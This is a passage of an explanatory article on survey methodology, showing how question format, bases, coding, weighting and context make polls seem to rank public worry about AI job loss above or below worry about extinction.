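# How survey questions rank job loss against extinction among public concerns about AI

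## What the polls ask and why their answers seem to conflict

Opinion polls on artificial intelligence (AI) seem to conflict on what the public fears. When people describe their worries in their own words, they often name job loss. Yet in a July 2023 poll, 70% of US voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, according to the AI Policy Institute's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI*.

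In 2021, the Pew Research Center found that job loss was one of the top reasons for Americans' concern about AI, as McClain and Park (2026) note in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*. But when Pew asked people to answer in their own words in 2025, a different worry led, and only 9% of those who saw high risks mentioned jobs. Whether jobs dominate such answers therefore has to be checked survey by survey.

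The voters behind the 70% figure were responding to the substance of the extinction statement, a single sentence published in 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit. The statement holds that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war, according to Rethink Priorities (2023), a research group that ran its own poll on it. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the statement.

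### Open and closed questions

An open-ended question lets people answer in their own words, and the pollster then sorts the answers into categories. A closed question supplies the options. The choice matters a great deal even on subjects that voters know well, because people recognise more than they recall. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* describes how Pew asked voters in both formats which one issue had mattered most to their vote in the 2008 presidential election. When the economy was on a list of five issues, 58% picked it. Without the list, 35% named it, and 43% gave an answer that was not among the five.

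The stem is the wording that introduces a question and sets what the answer is about. In the 2025 survey reported in *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, Pew Research Center used a stem that asked for the main reason people rated AI's risks for society as high. Because the question was about society and allowed only one reason, someone who was mostly afraid for their own wages might well have answered about something else.

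The base is the group from which a pollster calculates a percentage. For that Pew question, it was the 57% of adults who had rated the risks high. Overlooking a difference in bases can reverse a comparison between polls. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, reports that 29% of adults worried in early 2026 about losing their job or some of their hours to AI. YouGov (2026), a polling firm, found 36% concerned about nearly the same thing that spring, but it asked only employed people, while Annenberg's base was all adults, including the 30% who were not working. Without the non-workers, Annenberg's figure rises to about 41%. That is five points higher than YouGov's, a gap small enough that chance could explain it.

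### Six things a poll can measure

"Concern about AI" in a headline can stand for any of six quantities. Here they are with invented sample questions, as alike as the subject allows:

| Quantity | A question about jobs | A question about extinction |
|---|---|---|
| **Salience**: how readily a concern comes to mind without being mentioned | What, if anything, worries you about AI? (Count the answers that mention jobs.) | The same question. (Count the answers that mention extinction.) |
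| **Endorsement**: agreement with a statement that the pollster has put into words | Do you agree that protecting jobs from AI should be a global priority? | Do you agree that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority? |
| **Perceived likelihood**: how probable people think the outcome is | How likely is AI to reduce the number of jobs in the next 20 years? | How likely is AI to cause human extinction in the next 20 years? |
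| **Worry**: how much the prospect troubles people | How worried are you about AI replacing workers? | How worried are you about AI ending humanity? |
| **Priority under choice**: what people put first when they cannot have everything | Which should the government tackle first, job losses or extinction risk? (Read the share for jobs.) | The same question. (Read the share for extinction.) |
| **Personal stake**: the expectation that a threat will affect oneself or one's household | Do you expect AI to cost anyone in your household a job? | Do you expect AI to kill anyone in your household? |

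The same person can answer all of these questions honestly and still seem to change sides. A bookkeeper two years from retirement might think AI will do away with most bookkeeping and put the chance of extinction at 2%. If a pollster asks what worries her, she says jobs. She also agrees with the extinction statement, because she thinks a 2% chance of everyone dying is worth a good deal of effort to prevent. She would call extinction unlikely, put jobs first if she had to choose, and expect neither threat to reach her own household. A pollster who asked only the open question would correctly record her as worried about jobs, and one who asked only about the statement would correctly count her among the 70% who agreed with it.

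The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters, conducted in May and June 2026, in which 27% said it was likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI and 6% put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters called extinction likely but left AI out of their top two, which is roughly nine in ten of those who called it likely. A voter can care about an issue without ranking it in the top two, so the result doesn't establish the headline's claim that these voters don't care. It does show that people in a single sample can consider extinction likely without making AI a top priority, and differences between pollsters can't explain that gap.

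The same happens with jobs. In YouGov's spring survey, 64% expected AI to reduce the total number of US jobs and 76% were very or somewhat concerned about it replacing human jobs, but 36% of employed people were concerned about their own. These questions, all asked in the same week, measured expectations, general concern and personal concern about the same threat. In the same survey, 45% were concerned about the end of the human race. A reporter could therefore truthfully write that far more Americans worry about jobs than about extinction, or that workers worry less about their own jobs than Americans do about the end of humanity.

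Some of the six are harder to interpret for extinction than for jobs. Worry combines how likely an outcome seems with how bad it would be, and extinction tends to seem unlikely but would be extremely bad. Personal stake is even harder to interpret, because extinction would kill everyone alive at the time. A person who expects it has no personal stake only if they expect it to happen after they and everyone they live with have died.

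The AI Policy Institute acknowledged the gap between endorsement and salience in the 2023 release that announced the 70%. It wrote that AI was less salient as a political issue than other topics, and attributed this to AI's moderate impact up to then.

### Who runs the polls

Pew is a non-partisan research centre in Washington and a subsidiary of The Pew Charitable Trusts, its primary funder (Pew Research Center, 2023). Its stated purpose is to inform the public, journalists and decision-makers, and it repeats questions for years to track change. Eileen Yam, who directs its research on science and society, told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, that most of the debate about AI is among insiders and that Pew wants to include ordinary people. Many of them have given AI little thought, so Pew keeps technical terms out of its questions and often offers "not sure" as an answer.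 A third chose that answer when Pew asked whether AI would harm or benefit them personally.

Gallup has asked about AI every year since 2023 as part of a project with Bentley University on business in society. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 79% of respondents expect AI to reduce the number of US jobs over ten years. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 71% expect this over twenty years, with 14% not sure. Excluding the unsure respondents raises Pew's figure to about 83%, so the gap between the two polls may be partly due to how each handled people without an opinion.

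YouGov, which Our World in Data describes as a UK-based polling and market research firm, publishes its own polls and also runs surveys for clients. CBS News (2026) used it for a survey of 2,064 adults in May, and the AI Policy Institute used it for the 2023 poll. YouGov's name on a result therefore identifies who collected the answers, but a client may have chosen the questions.

The AI Policy Institute is an advocacy body that commissions polls. At its launch in 2023, it said the field lacked an organisation to "gauge and shape public opinion" and recommend legislation, and that it would fill that role. On its website, it now refers to independent research and polling. Its publicity is also worth checking for errors. The 2023 release gives the share of voters who think AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe as 83% in its opening lines and 86% in its list of findings. Only the toplines,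 the full table of questions and results, can show which figure is correct.

The 70% figure may still be accurate, since YouGov did the fieldwork and AI Impacts, a research group that compiled polls on AI, also reports that most people agree with the extinction statement. An advocate's influence is more likely to show in which questions it pays for. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), from a June survey, include three consecutive agree-or-disagree items on losing control of AI, AI smarter than humans and an "off switch", and between 82% and 86% of respondents agreed with each. The questionnaire is long, but it has no question about whether AI will take the respondent's job.

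### Samples and margins of error

Pew and Annenberg use random-sample panels, also called probability-based panels. The organisation picks people at random, for instance from a list of home addresses, and invites them to take surveys online. Nobody can volunteer. YouGov's panel is opt-in: people sign themselves up, and the firm then selects a sample that resembles the population. Both kinds of pollster also weight the answers, counting some people more than others so that the sample matches the country on traits such as age, education and past vote. In YouGov's spring survey the weights ran from about 0.05 to 5, so one respondent's answer could count nearly a hundred times as much as another's.

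Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* describes a test from the summer of 2021, in which Pew gave a common questionnaire to three opt-in and three probability-based samples, 29,937 adults in all. The average error of the opt-in samples was about twice as large. But Enns and Marshall (2026) argue that a random sample is no longer a useful signal of accuracy, and Rivers (2016), in *Pew Research*, presented an earlier Pew test as evidence that YouGov beat its competitors. Each party has an interest: Pew's own panel was among the six samples, Enns and Marshall work for a firm that conducts both kinds of survey, and Rivers was writing on YouGov's site. It seems reasonable to trust a random sample somewhat more, other things being equal, but to worry more about the question than about the panel. In both The Argument's poll of voters and YouGov's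 spring poll, a single sample gave sharply different answers to different questions, which flaws in recruitment can't explain.

Pollsters also aim to represent different groups. Pew and Annenberg survey all adults, and YouGov's spring survey covered adult citizens. The Argument polled registered voters, and the AI Policy Institute polled likely voters, a narrower group, in June. Because voters are older than adults in general and are all citizens, a figure for voters suits a question about elections but is slightly wrong as a measure of what Americans in general think.

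The margin of error describes how far a result might stray by the luck of the draw. For a share *p* among *n* respondents, the usual 95% margin is

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{d \times p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where *d*, the design effect, is the price of weighting: how much the uneven weights inflate the variance. Pollsters normally print the margin for *p* = 0.5, where it is widest. Annenberg's summer 2026 survey had 1,320 respondents and a design effect of 1.67. Without the design effect the formula gives 2.7 points, and with it about 3.5, which is the margin Annenberg reports.

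Published margins of error are hard to compare. The AI Policy Institute's 2023 poll had 1,001 respondents and a margin of 3.3 points; its June 2026 poll had 1,007 and a margin of 4.2. Since the samples are nearly the same size, the difference must come from the weighting or from how much of its effect the pollster included in the margin. Subgroups have wider margins than the whole sample, and so do differences between polls. If two independent surveys each have a margin of 3.5 points, their results must be about five points apart before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

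For an opt-in panel, the margin of error also assumes that weighting has corrected for whatever is unusual about people who sign up for surveys. For any panel, it covers only the error that comes from sampling. A margin of 3.3 points around 70% means that a different sample of voters, answering the same question in the same week, would probably have given a result between 67% and 73%. It doesn't measure how much the result would have changed if the pollster had asked a different question.

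## Asking people to name their concerns in their own words

Open-ended questions come closer than any other format to measuring salience, but they also leave the pollster with the most decisions to make after people have answered. The pollster has to group hundreds or thousands of answers into a short list of concerns with percentages, and how they do this can affect whether job loss ranks first or fifth.

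### From a question to a percentage

Pew's June 2025 survey is a convenient example because it published both the questionnaire and the full list of categories. Pew Research Center (2025) asked everyone to rate the risks of AI for society, from very low to very high. People who chose "high" or "very high" were then eligible for an open-ended question about "the main reason" for their rating.

The question asks only about society and allows only one reason. It also uses the word "risk", which suggests a danger more than an irritation, so someone who is merely sick of AI-written emails might not think that worth mentioning.

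The pollster also has to decide who gets the question. Reading free text is slow, so pollsters often ask only part of the sample open-ended questions. Pew asked this one of a random half of the people who had rated the risks high, 1,515 in all. Halving a group at random only widens the margin of error. Leaving out everyone who rated the risks as medium or wasn't sure matters more, because the result excludes their worries, which may have been different.

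Nearly everyone took the Pew Research Center (2025) survey online, where the text box had no character limit. Explaining an answer takes more work than clicking on an option, and many people skip it. Only 1% didn't rate the risks, but 16% gave no answer when Pew asked them to explain their rating.

Once the answers are in, the pollster needs a codebook, which is a list of categories with rules for what belongs in each. Pollsters often build one by reading a batch of answers and grouping similar ones. The breadth of the categories affects the ranking as much as what people wrote. Pew's largest category in 2025, the erosion of human abilities and connections (27%), combined five narrower ones, including becoming dependent, thinking less or getting lazy (22%), harm to education and the arts (4%) and loss of social connection (2%). Job loss (9%) was not combined with any other category.

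Coders then read every answer and assign it to a category. Pew Research Center allowed more than one category per answer, so the percentages add up to more than 100. An answer such as "People will lose their jobs and forget how to think" would presumably be counted in two categories.

Pew calculated its percentages from everyone who was asked the question, including those who left the box empty. Excluding them would have raised the share naming job loss from 9% to about 11%.

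### Why job loss fell from first place to joint fifth

Pew had asked a similar question in November 2021, in a survey of 10,260 adults. The two sets of results, from the toplines of Pew Research Center (2022) and Pew Research Center, look like this:

| | November 2021 | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What people explained | Why they were more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI computer programs in daily life | Why they rated the risks of AI for society as high or very high |
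| Share of adults who qualified | 37% | 57% (Pew asked a random half of them) |
| Largest categories | Job loss 19% | Eroded abilities and connections 27% |
| | Surveillance, hacking and privacy 16% | Inaccurate information 18% |
| | Lost human connection and qualities 12% | Loss of control over AI 17% |
| | AI becoming too powerful 8% | Misuse, such as scams and hacking 11% |
| | Misuse 8% | Job loss 9% |
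| | Too much reliance on AI 7% | Distrust of AI or tech companies 9% |
| No answer | 20% | 16% |

The fall from 19% to 9% in the share naming job loss is too large to be explained by chance. (Job loss's three-point lead over privacy in 2021 could be chance, so its first place that year was uncertain.) But the two surveys differed in their question wording, the respondents their percentages were based on, their dates and how they coded answers, and any of these differences could have lowered the figure for job loss.

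The 2021 question was about daily life, and work is a large part of daily life for many adults. The 2025 question was about risks to society. The preceding questions also differed, which may have mattered more than the wording. In 2021, the open-ended question came right after one that described AI as programs "designed to learn tasks that humans typically do", which is close to a description of losing your job to a machine. In 2025, Pew gave this explanation about a dozen questions before the open-ended one.

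Before the open-ended question, Pew Research Center's 2025 questionnaire asked how important it was to be able to tell whether AI or people had made a picture, video or text. It also asked how much control people had over AI in their lives and whether they wanted more. Shortly before the open-ended question, it asked how concerned respondents were that people's ability to do things on their own would get worse. The three largest categories of open-ended answers were eroded abilities, inaccurate information and loss of control, which match these subjects. None of the earlier questions mentioned jobs. The match doesn't prove that the earlier questions caused the answers, since Pew may have chosen these subjects because people already worried about them. But the 2025 answers weren't entirely unprompted, and a poll designed to measure salience should put the open-ended question first.

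The 2021 base may also have favoured job loss, because Pew asked only people who were more concerned than excited, and so may have selected people inclined to think about jobs. Pew Research Center's *AI and Human Enhancement* reports that 40% of people without a bachelor's degree were more concerned than excited, compared with 32% of graduates. People with a high school education or less were also three times as likely as those with a postgraduate degree to be concerned about AI doing repetitive tasks at work (36% and 12%). The 2021 base also left out the 45% who were equally concerned and excited. The 2025 base was one and a half times as large and included people who saw a lot of good in AI. Pew Research Center found that 15% of adults rated both the risks and the benefits as high.

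ChatGPT came out a year after the first survey. According to Pew Research Center, 47% of adults had heard a lot about AI by June 2025, up from 26% in December 2022, and 62% said they interacted with it at least several times a week. It's easier to worry about becoming dependent on something once you use it. It seems less likely that people had stopped worrying about jobs, since the share expecting AI to lead to fewer jobs rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026 (McClain and Park).

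The way Pew grouped answers accounts for part of the change in rank. In 2021, it reported lost human connection (12%) and too much reliance on AI (7%) separately, while in 2025 it combined similar answers. If it had combined them in 2021, the group would have had between 12% and 19%, depending on how many answers mentioned both, and at 19% it would have tied with job loss. But even if Pew had split up the 2025 group, job loss would still have been well behind dependence and laziness (22%).

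Coding also cannot easily explain why the percentage for job loss itself fell. The category was narrow and had almost the same name in both years, so coders probably recognised it equally well each time. The percentages for all categories add up to about 117 in 2021 and 129 in 2025, so coders seem to have assigned more categories per answer in the later survey, which if anything should have raised the figure for job loss.

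Another result from the 2025 survey shows how much the wording of a question and the choice of whom to ask can together affect the answers. Pew Research Center asked 421 people who had rated the benefits of AI as low for their main reason, and sorted their answers into nearly the same categories. Only 7% gave answers about control, compared with 17% of those explaining why they had rated the risks as high. Both groups were surveyed at the same time, so timing can't explain the difference. The shares mentioning job loss were similar, at 7% and 9% respectively.

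*How Teens Use and View AI* (Sidoti and Bishop, 2026) covers teenagers' reasons, in their own words, for thinking that AI would be good or bad for society. Pew Research Center (2026) interviewed the 1,458 respondents, aged 13 to 17, in September and October 2025. The California School Boards Association's article *A top reason teens are using AI chatbots is homework help* reports that 26% expected a negative effect on society over the next 20 years. It lists overreliance and lost critical thinking first among their concerns, followed by job loss. An unofficial summary of *How Teens Use and View AI* gives 34% for overreliance and lost critical thinking and 25% for job loss. Job loss therefore had nearly three times its share among adults, who had been surveyed only months earlier with a question that was also about society. The teenagers were considering a 20-year period in which most of them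 would be starting work.

None of this shows how much of the fall from 19% to 9% was a real change in what Americans fear. To find out, Pew could repeat the 2021 follow-up with the same wording and the same kind of respondents, and have the same coders sort the old and new answers together. Pew has repeated the closed question about concern and excitement every year. The June 2026 topline (Pew Research Center, 2026) doesn't include an open-ended follow-up to that question, although Pew held some questions back.

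### Putting the answers on a common base

Multiplying each percentage by the share of adults who qualified for the question puts the two surveys on the same base. For job loss:

$$0.37 \times 0.19 \approx 0.07 \qquad\qquad 0.57 \times 0.09 \approx 0.05$$

The share of all adults who qualified for the question and named job loss fell from about 7% in 2021 to about 5% in 2025, assuming the random half that Pew asked was representative of everyone who qualified. That two-point drop is only slightly more than chance could produce. The rest of the ten-point drop among those asked came from a larger share of adults qualifying for the question in 2025.

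The same calculation for AI's power or people's control over it gives

$$0.37 \times 0.08 \approx 0.03 \qquad\qquad 0.57 \times 0.17 \approx 0.10$$

Most of this apparent tripling depends on which categories the reader treats as equivalent. The 17% combines two narrower categories in Pew Research Center's topline, "AI taking over" (9%) and "No control over AI" (8%). Only "AI taking over" clearly matches the 2021 category, which was about AI getting too powerful and outsmarting people. On that comparison, the share of adults naming the concern rose from 3% in 2021 to 5% in 2025, when it was level with job loss.

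Each of these figures is the smallest share of adults who could have named the concern if Pew had asked everyone. In 2021, 63% of adults didn't qualify for the question, including the 45% who said they were equally concerned and excited. Some of that 45% would surely have named jobs. If the adults who didn't qualify had named job loss as often as those who did qualify, the shares would have been 19% in 2021 and 9% in 2025. They could have been higher still, because people who left the box empty may also have worried about jobs, as may those for whom jobs were only the second most important reason.

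A reporter would therefore be wrong to write that 5% of Americans worry about AI taking jobs, because the figure is a minimum and counts only people who offered job loss as a main reason. That is a much stricter test than whether they worry about it.

The same point about bases applies to the teenage figures. If the summary's 25% is correct, about 6% or 7% of all teenagers named job loss, close to both adult figures. The headline share was highest where the base was smallest: 25% of a base of 26%, 19% of a base of 37% and 9% of a base of 57%. Three surveys with different questions and age groups can't establish a rule, but this pattern is what one would expect if people who think of jobs first tend to be among the most negative about AI, and widening the base adds people who think of something else. The simplest solution for a poll meant to rank concerns among the whole public is to ask everyone.

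Comparing two concerns within one survey is safer than comparing one concern across two surveys, because the question wording, the group of respondents and the date are the same. In June 2025, control came up about twice as often as job loss. Whether people thought of extinction more often than of jobs depends on what they wrote about control.

### What "loss of control" covers

Neither of Pew's lists has a category for human extinction. The answers about control come closest, but they vary a great deal. Pew quotes one from a man in his sixties that begins, "Society will be too slow to regulate and control AI," and goes on to mention policies, legislation and upheaval. A person could hold that view without ever having considered that AI might kill everyone.

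Pew's Eileen Yam described to 80,000 Hours how the answers varied. She saw the man's answer as about control at the policy level. Another respondent wrote that AI had "already surpassed human intellect" and called this scary and dangerous, which one of Yam's colleagues tagged as a Terminator scenario. Yam also thought that being unable to recognise AI-made content was part of the unease about control. She called inaccurate information and lack of control two sides of the same coin, although Pew lists them separately.

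So the 17% isn't a count of people who fear extinction, or even a reliable upper limit, because some of those people could be counted in other categories. Someone afraid that terrorists will use AI to design a plague, for example, would probably be counted under misuse.

Some indirect evidence suggests that few people explicitly mentioned extinction. Pew gave separate categories to environmental harm and inequality, with 2% each, and to general dislike of AI, with 1%. If several percent had written that AI would wipe out humanity, Pew would probably have given them a category too. But Pew may have counted such answers under "AI taking over", and someone would have to reread the answers in that category to find out how many there were.

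A keyword search wouldn't reliably show which concern a person means. A teacher quoted by Pew Research Center wrote about human traits that AI was "slowly taking over from us". She meant children's curiosity and problem-solving, and Pew put her answer under eroded abilities. In 2021, a woman in her seventies wrote that AI would eliminate jobs and asked, "Then what will those people do to survive in life?" Pew counted this as job loss. A search for "taking over" and "survive" would have counted both women as afraid of extinction.

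Because the meaning depends on a reader's judgement, a careful pollster uses double coding: two people code the same answers without seeing each other's decisions, and the pollster compares the results. Simply reporting how often they agreed is misleading, because two coders will agree about most answers just by leaving them out of a small category. Cohen's kappa, a standard agreement statistic, corrects for this:

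$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the share of answers on which the coders agreed, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would have agreed by chance, given how often each of them used the category. Kappa is 1 if they always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance.

Suppose two coders read 200 answers and each puts 34 of them (17%) under "control". They both choose 24 of the same answers, and each chooses 10 that the other doesn't. Neither chooses the remaining 156, so they agree on 180 of the 200, or 90%. By chance, they would have agreed on 0.17² + 0.83², or about 71.8%. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.718) / (1 − 0.718), or about 0.65. Despite the 90% agreement overall, they disagreed about 20 of the 44 answers that at least one of them put under "control".

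The problem gets worse as categories get smaller. If each coder marks 4 of the 200 answers as being about extinction and they have only 2 in common, they agree 98% of the time, but kappa is only 0.49. A pollster who wants to report how many people mentioned extinction should therefore calculate kappa for that category alone and publish the rule the coders followed. The rule could be to count an answer only if it refers to the death of all or most people, with a separate category for AI taking power. Pew Research Center's 2025 topline has no agreement figure for any category, so readers can't judge how much the 17% depended on who coded the answers.

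### When the question doesn't mention AI

Pew's questions told people that the subject was AI, but Gallup asks a broader question that doesn't mention it: "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" Gallup (2026) asked 1,200 adults this question by telephone in July 2026. The most common answers were the government or poor leadership (28%), immigration (12%), the economy in general (11%) and the cost of living (11%). Unemployment or jobs came to 1%, and "Advancement of computers/technology", the category where AI would most naturally belong, to less than 0.5%.

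The July results weren't unusual. Unemployment varied between 1% and 3% from January to July. An earlier topline from Gallup (2026) shows technology at 1% in December 2025, and it reached 1% again in April. Gallup's trend table puts it at 1% in both polls after July. Technology never rose above 1% in the eleven polls from November 2025 onwards.

These rows can't be used to rank the two threats from AI. "Unemployment" includes job losses from any cause, and "technology" could include complaints about phones or social media. A person who says that AI is taking people's jobs could belong in either category or in both, since Gallup accepts more than one answer and its July percentages add up to 133. Gallup's *The World's Most Important Problem* (2026) found work among the top concerns across 107 countries, but someone who says there isn't enough work may not be thinking of AI.

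Political scientists have long used answers to this question to measure how important issues are to voters, though some have doubted that the answers measure this. Christopher Wlezien argued in 2005 that the question conflates how important an issue is with how much of a problem it is. A voter may care about the economy more than anything else and still not name it while it is doing well. Robert Johns examined a similar ambiguity in 2010. When British surveys ask for the most important issue, people may name what matters to them personally or what they think matters to the country.

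Wlezien's point applies to AI. The 71% of adults who told Pew Research Center in June that they expected AI to reduce jobs over 20 years could still think that another problem was more important "today". Extinction is even less of a present-day problem, so a person could think that nothing matters more than preventing it and still name grocery prices when Gallup asks.

Still, it's reasonable to conclude that extinction rarely occupies people's minds, even among those who call it likely. People who are really frightened of something usually don't need reminding of it. The Argument found that spring that 27% of voters consider extinction from AI likely, so one might expect at least a few of them to mention it when asked about the country's biggest problem. If even one in fifty had done so, and Gallup had counted their answers under technology, those answers alone would have brought that category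 to 0.5%. But the same reasoning applies to jobs. Even if every mention of unemployment in July had been about AI, only about one in seventy of those who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs would have mentioned it. Neither threat is prominent in the answers to Gallup's question, and the gap between them in other polls nearly disappears.

The concerns people mention are better evidence than the ones they leave out. Someone who names job loss without prompting has almost certainly thought about it before, but a person who doesn't name it may be unconcerned about jobs, may have several larger concerns, or may have been in a hurry.

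People are also more likely to leave out a concern that's unfamiliar or hard to explain. "Job loss" takes two words, and most adults know someone it has happened to. Nobody has experienced human extinction, and a respondent who wants to name it may feel obliged to explain how AI could cause it. Some will pick an easier answer, and others will be among the 16% to 20% who give none. A list of options would spare them the effort, but it would also suggest concerns they hadn't thought of.

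Films make up for some of this difficulty. Yam told 80,000 Hours that a notable share of the open-ended answers mentioned *The Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and she thought such films had primed people to be wary of AI decades before chatbots existed. Because films give people a quick way to express a fear of machines taking over, that fear may come up more often in open-ended answers than an equally strong fear that no film has made famous. Film references also make the answers harder to code, since a person who types "Terminator" might expect humanity to die out, might mean that companies are losing control of their products, or might be joking. To find out which, a pollster could add a follow-up question such as "What do you think would happen?"

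## Asking people to agree that extinction risk should be a priority

A person who would never bring up extinction can still agree with a statement about it. Agree-or-disagree questions measure endorsement well, but they can't show which threat people rank first.

The main polls on the extinction statement date from 2023. Newer surveys tend to ask about worry instead. For example, the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported in September that 73% of respondents were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. The closest recent agree-or-disagree questions are the three about controlling AI in the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll.

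### The newest statements

In one of three items, the AI Policy Institute asked likely voters in June whether they agreed that "there is a serious risk of losing control of these systems" and that Congress should make sure the risk is dealt with. Among Democrats, 87% agreed, as did 82% of Republicans. The item combines a claim with a demand on Congress, so people who thought the risk was small but wanted Congress to keep an eye on it had no accurate answer, and most of them probably agreed.

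On another item, 86% agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed "off switch". It's hard to see why anyone would object unless they knew that such a switch might be difficult to build. The question didn't mention this difficulty, although the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the report on the poll, mentions that academics have long treated reliable shutdown as an open problem.

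Other questions in the same poll gave arguments from supporters and critics before asking for a view. Support ranged from 55% for shared international safety standards to 71% for mandatory safety tests before release. Opposition ranged from 13% to 26%, compared with 6% to 8% for the three one-sided statements. The proposals differed from those in the one-sided statements, so the arguments may explain only part of the difference. But the AI Policy Institute writes in its online summary that "The size of the oversight majority depends on the question."

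### What the July 2023 poll found

AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a list the group updated until 2024, gives more detail on the AI Policy Institute's 2023 poll than the institute's press release does. It reports that 70% agreed with the extinction statement and 11% disagreed, leaving 19% who did neither.

The list also shows that 86% of voters, not 83%, thought AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe. Of all voters, 28% called this extremely likely, 25% very likely and 33% somewhat likely, so only 53% chose one of the two stronger answers. The headline figure counted three of the four substantive options. Voters could reject the idea only by calling it "not at all" likely, which 7% did.

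According to the AI Policy Institute release, 76% of voters "believe" that AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. But the answers in AI Impacts' list are about concern, with 24% extremely concerned, 19% very concerned and 33% somewhat concerned. The institute inferred belief from concern, which is fair, since someone who is somewhat concerned presumably thinks the threat is possible. However, the 76% doesn't measure how likely voters think the threat is.

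### The same sentence in other polls

Two other pollsters, YouGov and Rethink Priorities, had polled people on the extinction statement in early June 2023, days after its publication. YouGov did so in its own survey, *Views on AI* (2023). Rethink Priorities asked the same people both whether they agreed with the statement and whether they supported it.

| Poll | Respondents | In favour | Against | Neither | In favour, among those who took a side |
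|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, June | 2,000 adult citizens | 55% | 18% | 27% | 75% |
| Rethink Priorities, June (agree/disagree) | 2,407 adults | 59% | 26% | 15% | 69% |
| Rethink Priorities, June (support/oppose) | The same adults | 58% | 22% | 20% | 73% |
| AI Policy Institute, July | 1,001 voters | 70% | 11% | 19% | 86% |

The comparison between the two YouGov polls is the most useful, because the same firm used the same sentence in both and got results 15 points apart. The margins of error were 2.6 and 3.3 points, so the gap is too large to be due to chance.

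A neutral or "not sure" option lowers agreement because some undecided people choose it instead of agreeing. This could explain part of the gap between the YouGov polls. If as many people had taken a side in June as in July, and the additional people had split the same way as those who did take a side, agreement in June would have been about 61%. The option can't explain the gap between the Rethink Priorities and AI Policy Institute polls, because Rethink Priorities had fewer neutral or unsure respondents and more than twice as many who disagreed.

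The difference between voters and adults in general probably doesn't explain the whole gap between 59% and 70%. If a third of adults aren't voters, agreement among non-voters would have to be as low as 37% to account for it. The difference may still explain some of the gap. Non-voters may well be less sure about AI, and Rethink Priorities estimated the most disagreement among people aged 18 to 24, who vote less than older people.

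The effect of weighting is harder to assess. Rethink Priorities recruited people through Prolific, a site where volunteers take paid surveys. It then used a statistical model to estimate opinion in each demographic group and combined the groups in proportion to the population. The model can't correct for traits it leaves out, so Prolific users may be more willing to disagree than the public is. But YouGov, the firm the institute used, found even less agreement in its own poll than Rethink Priorities did, so an unusual Prolific sample isn't needed to explain why the 70% stands out.

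Answers to a related question suggest that opinion didn't change between June and July. In the YouGov polls on AI Impacts' list, support for a six-month pause on some AI development was 58% in April, 56% in June and 58% in August.

The remaining explanation is context, meaning the questions that came before the statement. The institute's questionnaire also asked voters whether they agreed that they were afraid of AI (55% did), that it would be good if AI progress stopped or slowed significantly (62%) and that tech executives couldn't be trusted to regulate themselves (82%). If those items came first, many people would have agreed with several warnings before they reached the one about extinction. In YouGov's June survey, the published questions just before the statement were about schools and AI-generated images. Context is the most likely reason for much of the gap, but only a split-ballot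 experiment that varied the preceding questions could confirm it.

Rethink Priorities got similar results from its two formats (59% and 58%), but this is weaker confirmation than it seems. Although the order of the formats varied, everyone answered both, and people who have just agreed with a statement will usually say they support it too.

### What agreement commits a person to

The Center for AI Safety wrote the sentence for people to sign, so it had reason to choose wording that would put off as few of them as possible. A survey question, by contrast, is informative only if people with different views give different answers.

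Several words make the sentence easy to accept. "A global priority" allows for any number of others. "Alongside" groups AI with pandemics and nuclear war without ranking it above them or anything else. "Mitigating" could mean anything from funding a few researchers to banning advanced AI worldwide. The sentence doesn't mention any downside, such as higher taxes or slower medical progress, so someone who would spend a little on the problem and someone who would shut down every data centre can both agree.

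People can also agree with the statement while thinking extinction is unlikely. Half of Rethink Priorities' respondents put the chance of extinction by 2100 at about 15% or less. Since 59% agreed with the statement, at least 9% of adults must have both agreed and given a chance that low, and the true overlap is probably much larger.

Comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war could raise or lower agreement. Nuclear war already frightens people. In August 2025, 55% of the adults YouGov surveyed picked it as one of the most likely causes of human extinction, and 26% picked a pandemic. Some respondents may agree with the statement because preventing such disasters sounds right. Others may want governments to deal with AI risk but object to putting it in the same class as nuclear war. Rethink Priorities warned that people might support concrete measures without accepting the comparison, or accept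 the comparison without supporting any particular measure.

An even less controversial statement gets more agreement. In a 2023 survey by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, 71% of Americans "totally" agreed that AI requires careful management. This doesn't show that they worry more about careless management than about extinction or job loss.

If agreeing requires so little of people, it may not lead to much action. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that communication centred on existential risk hasn't produced sustained mobilisation. They attribute this to psychological barriers, including people's reluctance to think about death, so weak commitment isn't the only possible explanation.

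### The same format applied to jobs

The 70% agreement about extinction and the 9% of open-ended answers naming job loss come from different question formats, so comparing them doesn't show only how people view the two threats. AI Impacts lists several polls from the same period that asked people whether they agreed with statements about jobs. Ipsos, a polling firm, asked whether the government should act to prevent potential job losses from AI. In March 2023, 64% agreed and 19% disagreed, and in April 63% agreed and 26% disagreed. Both levels of agreement are within the 55% to 70% range for the extinction statement.

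In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,415 people that May, 61% thought AI's uncontrollable effects could put humankind's future at risk, and 62% thought companies that replace workers with AI should pay a penalty. The jobs item was arguably harder to accept, because it specified who would have to pay, yet it drew about the same level of agreement. Endorsement questions give little evidence that the public ranks either threat above the other.

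### How much acquiescence could inflate the result

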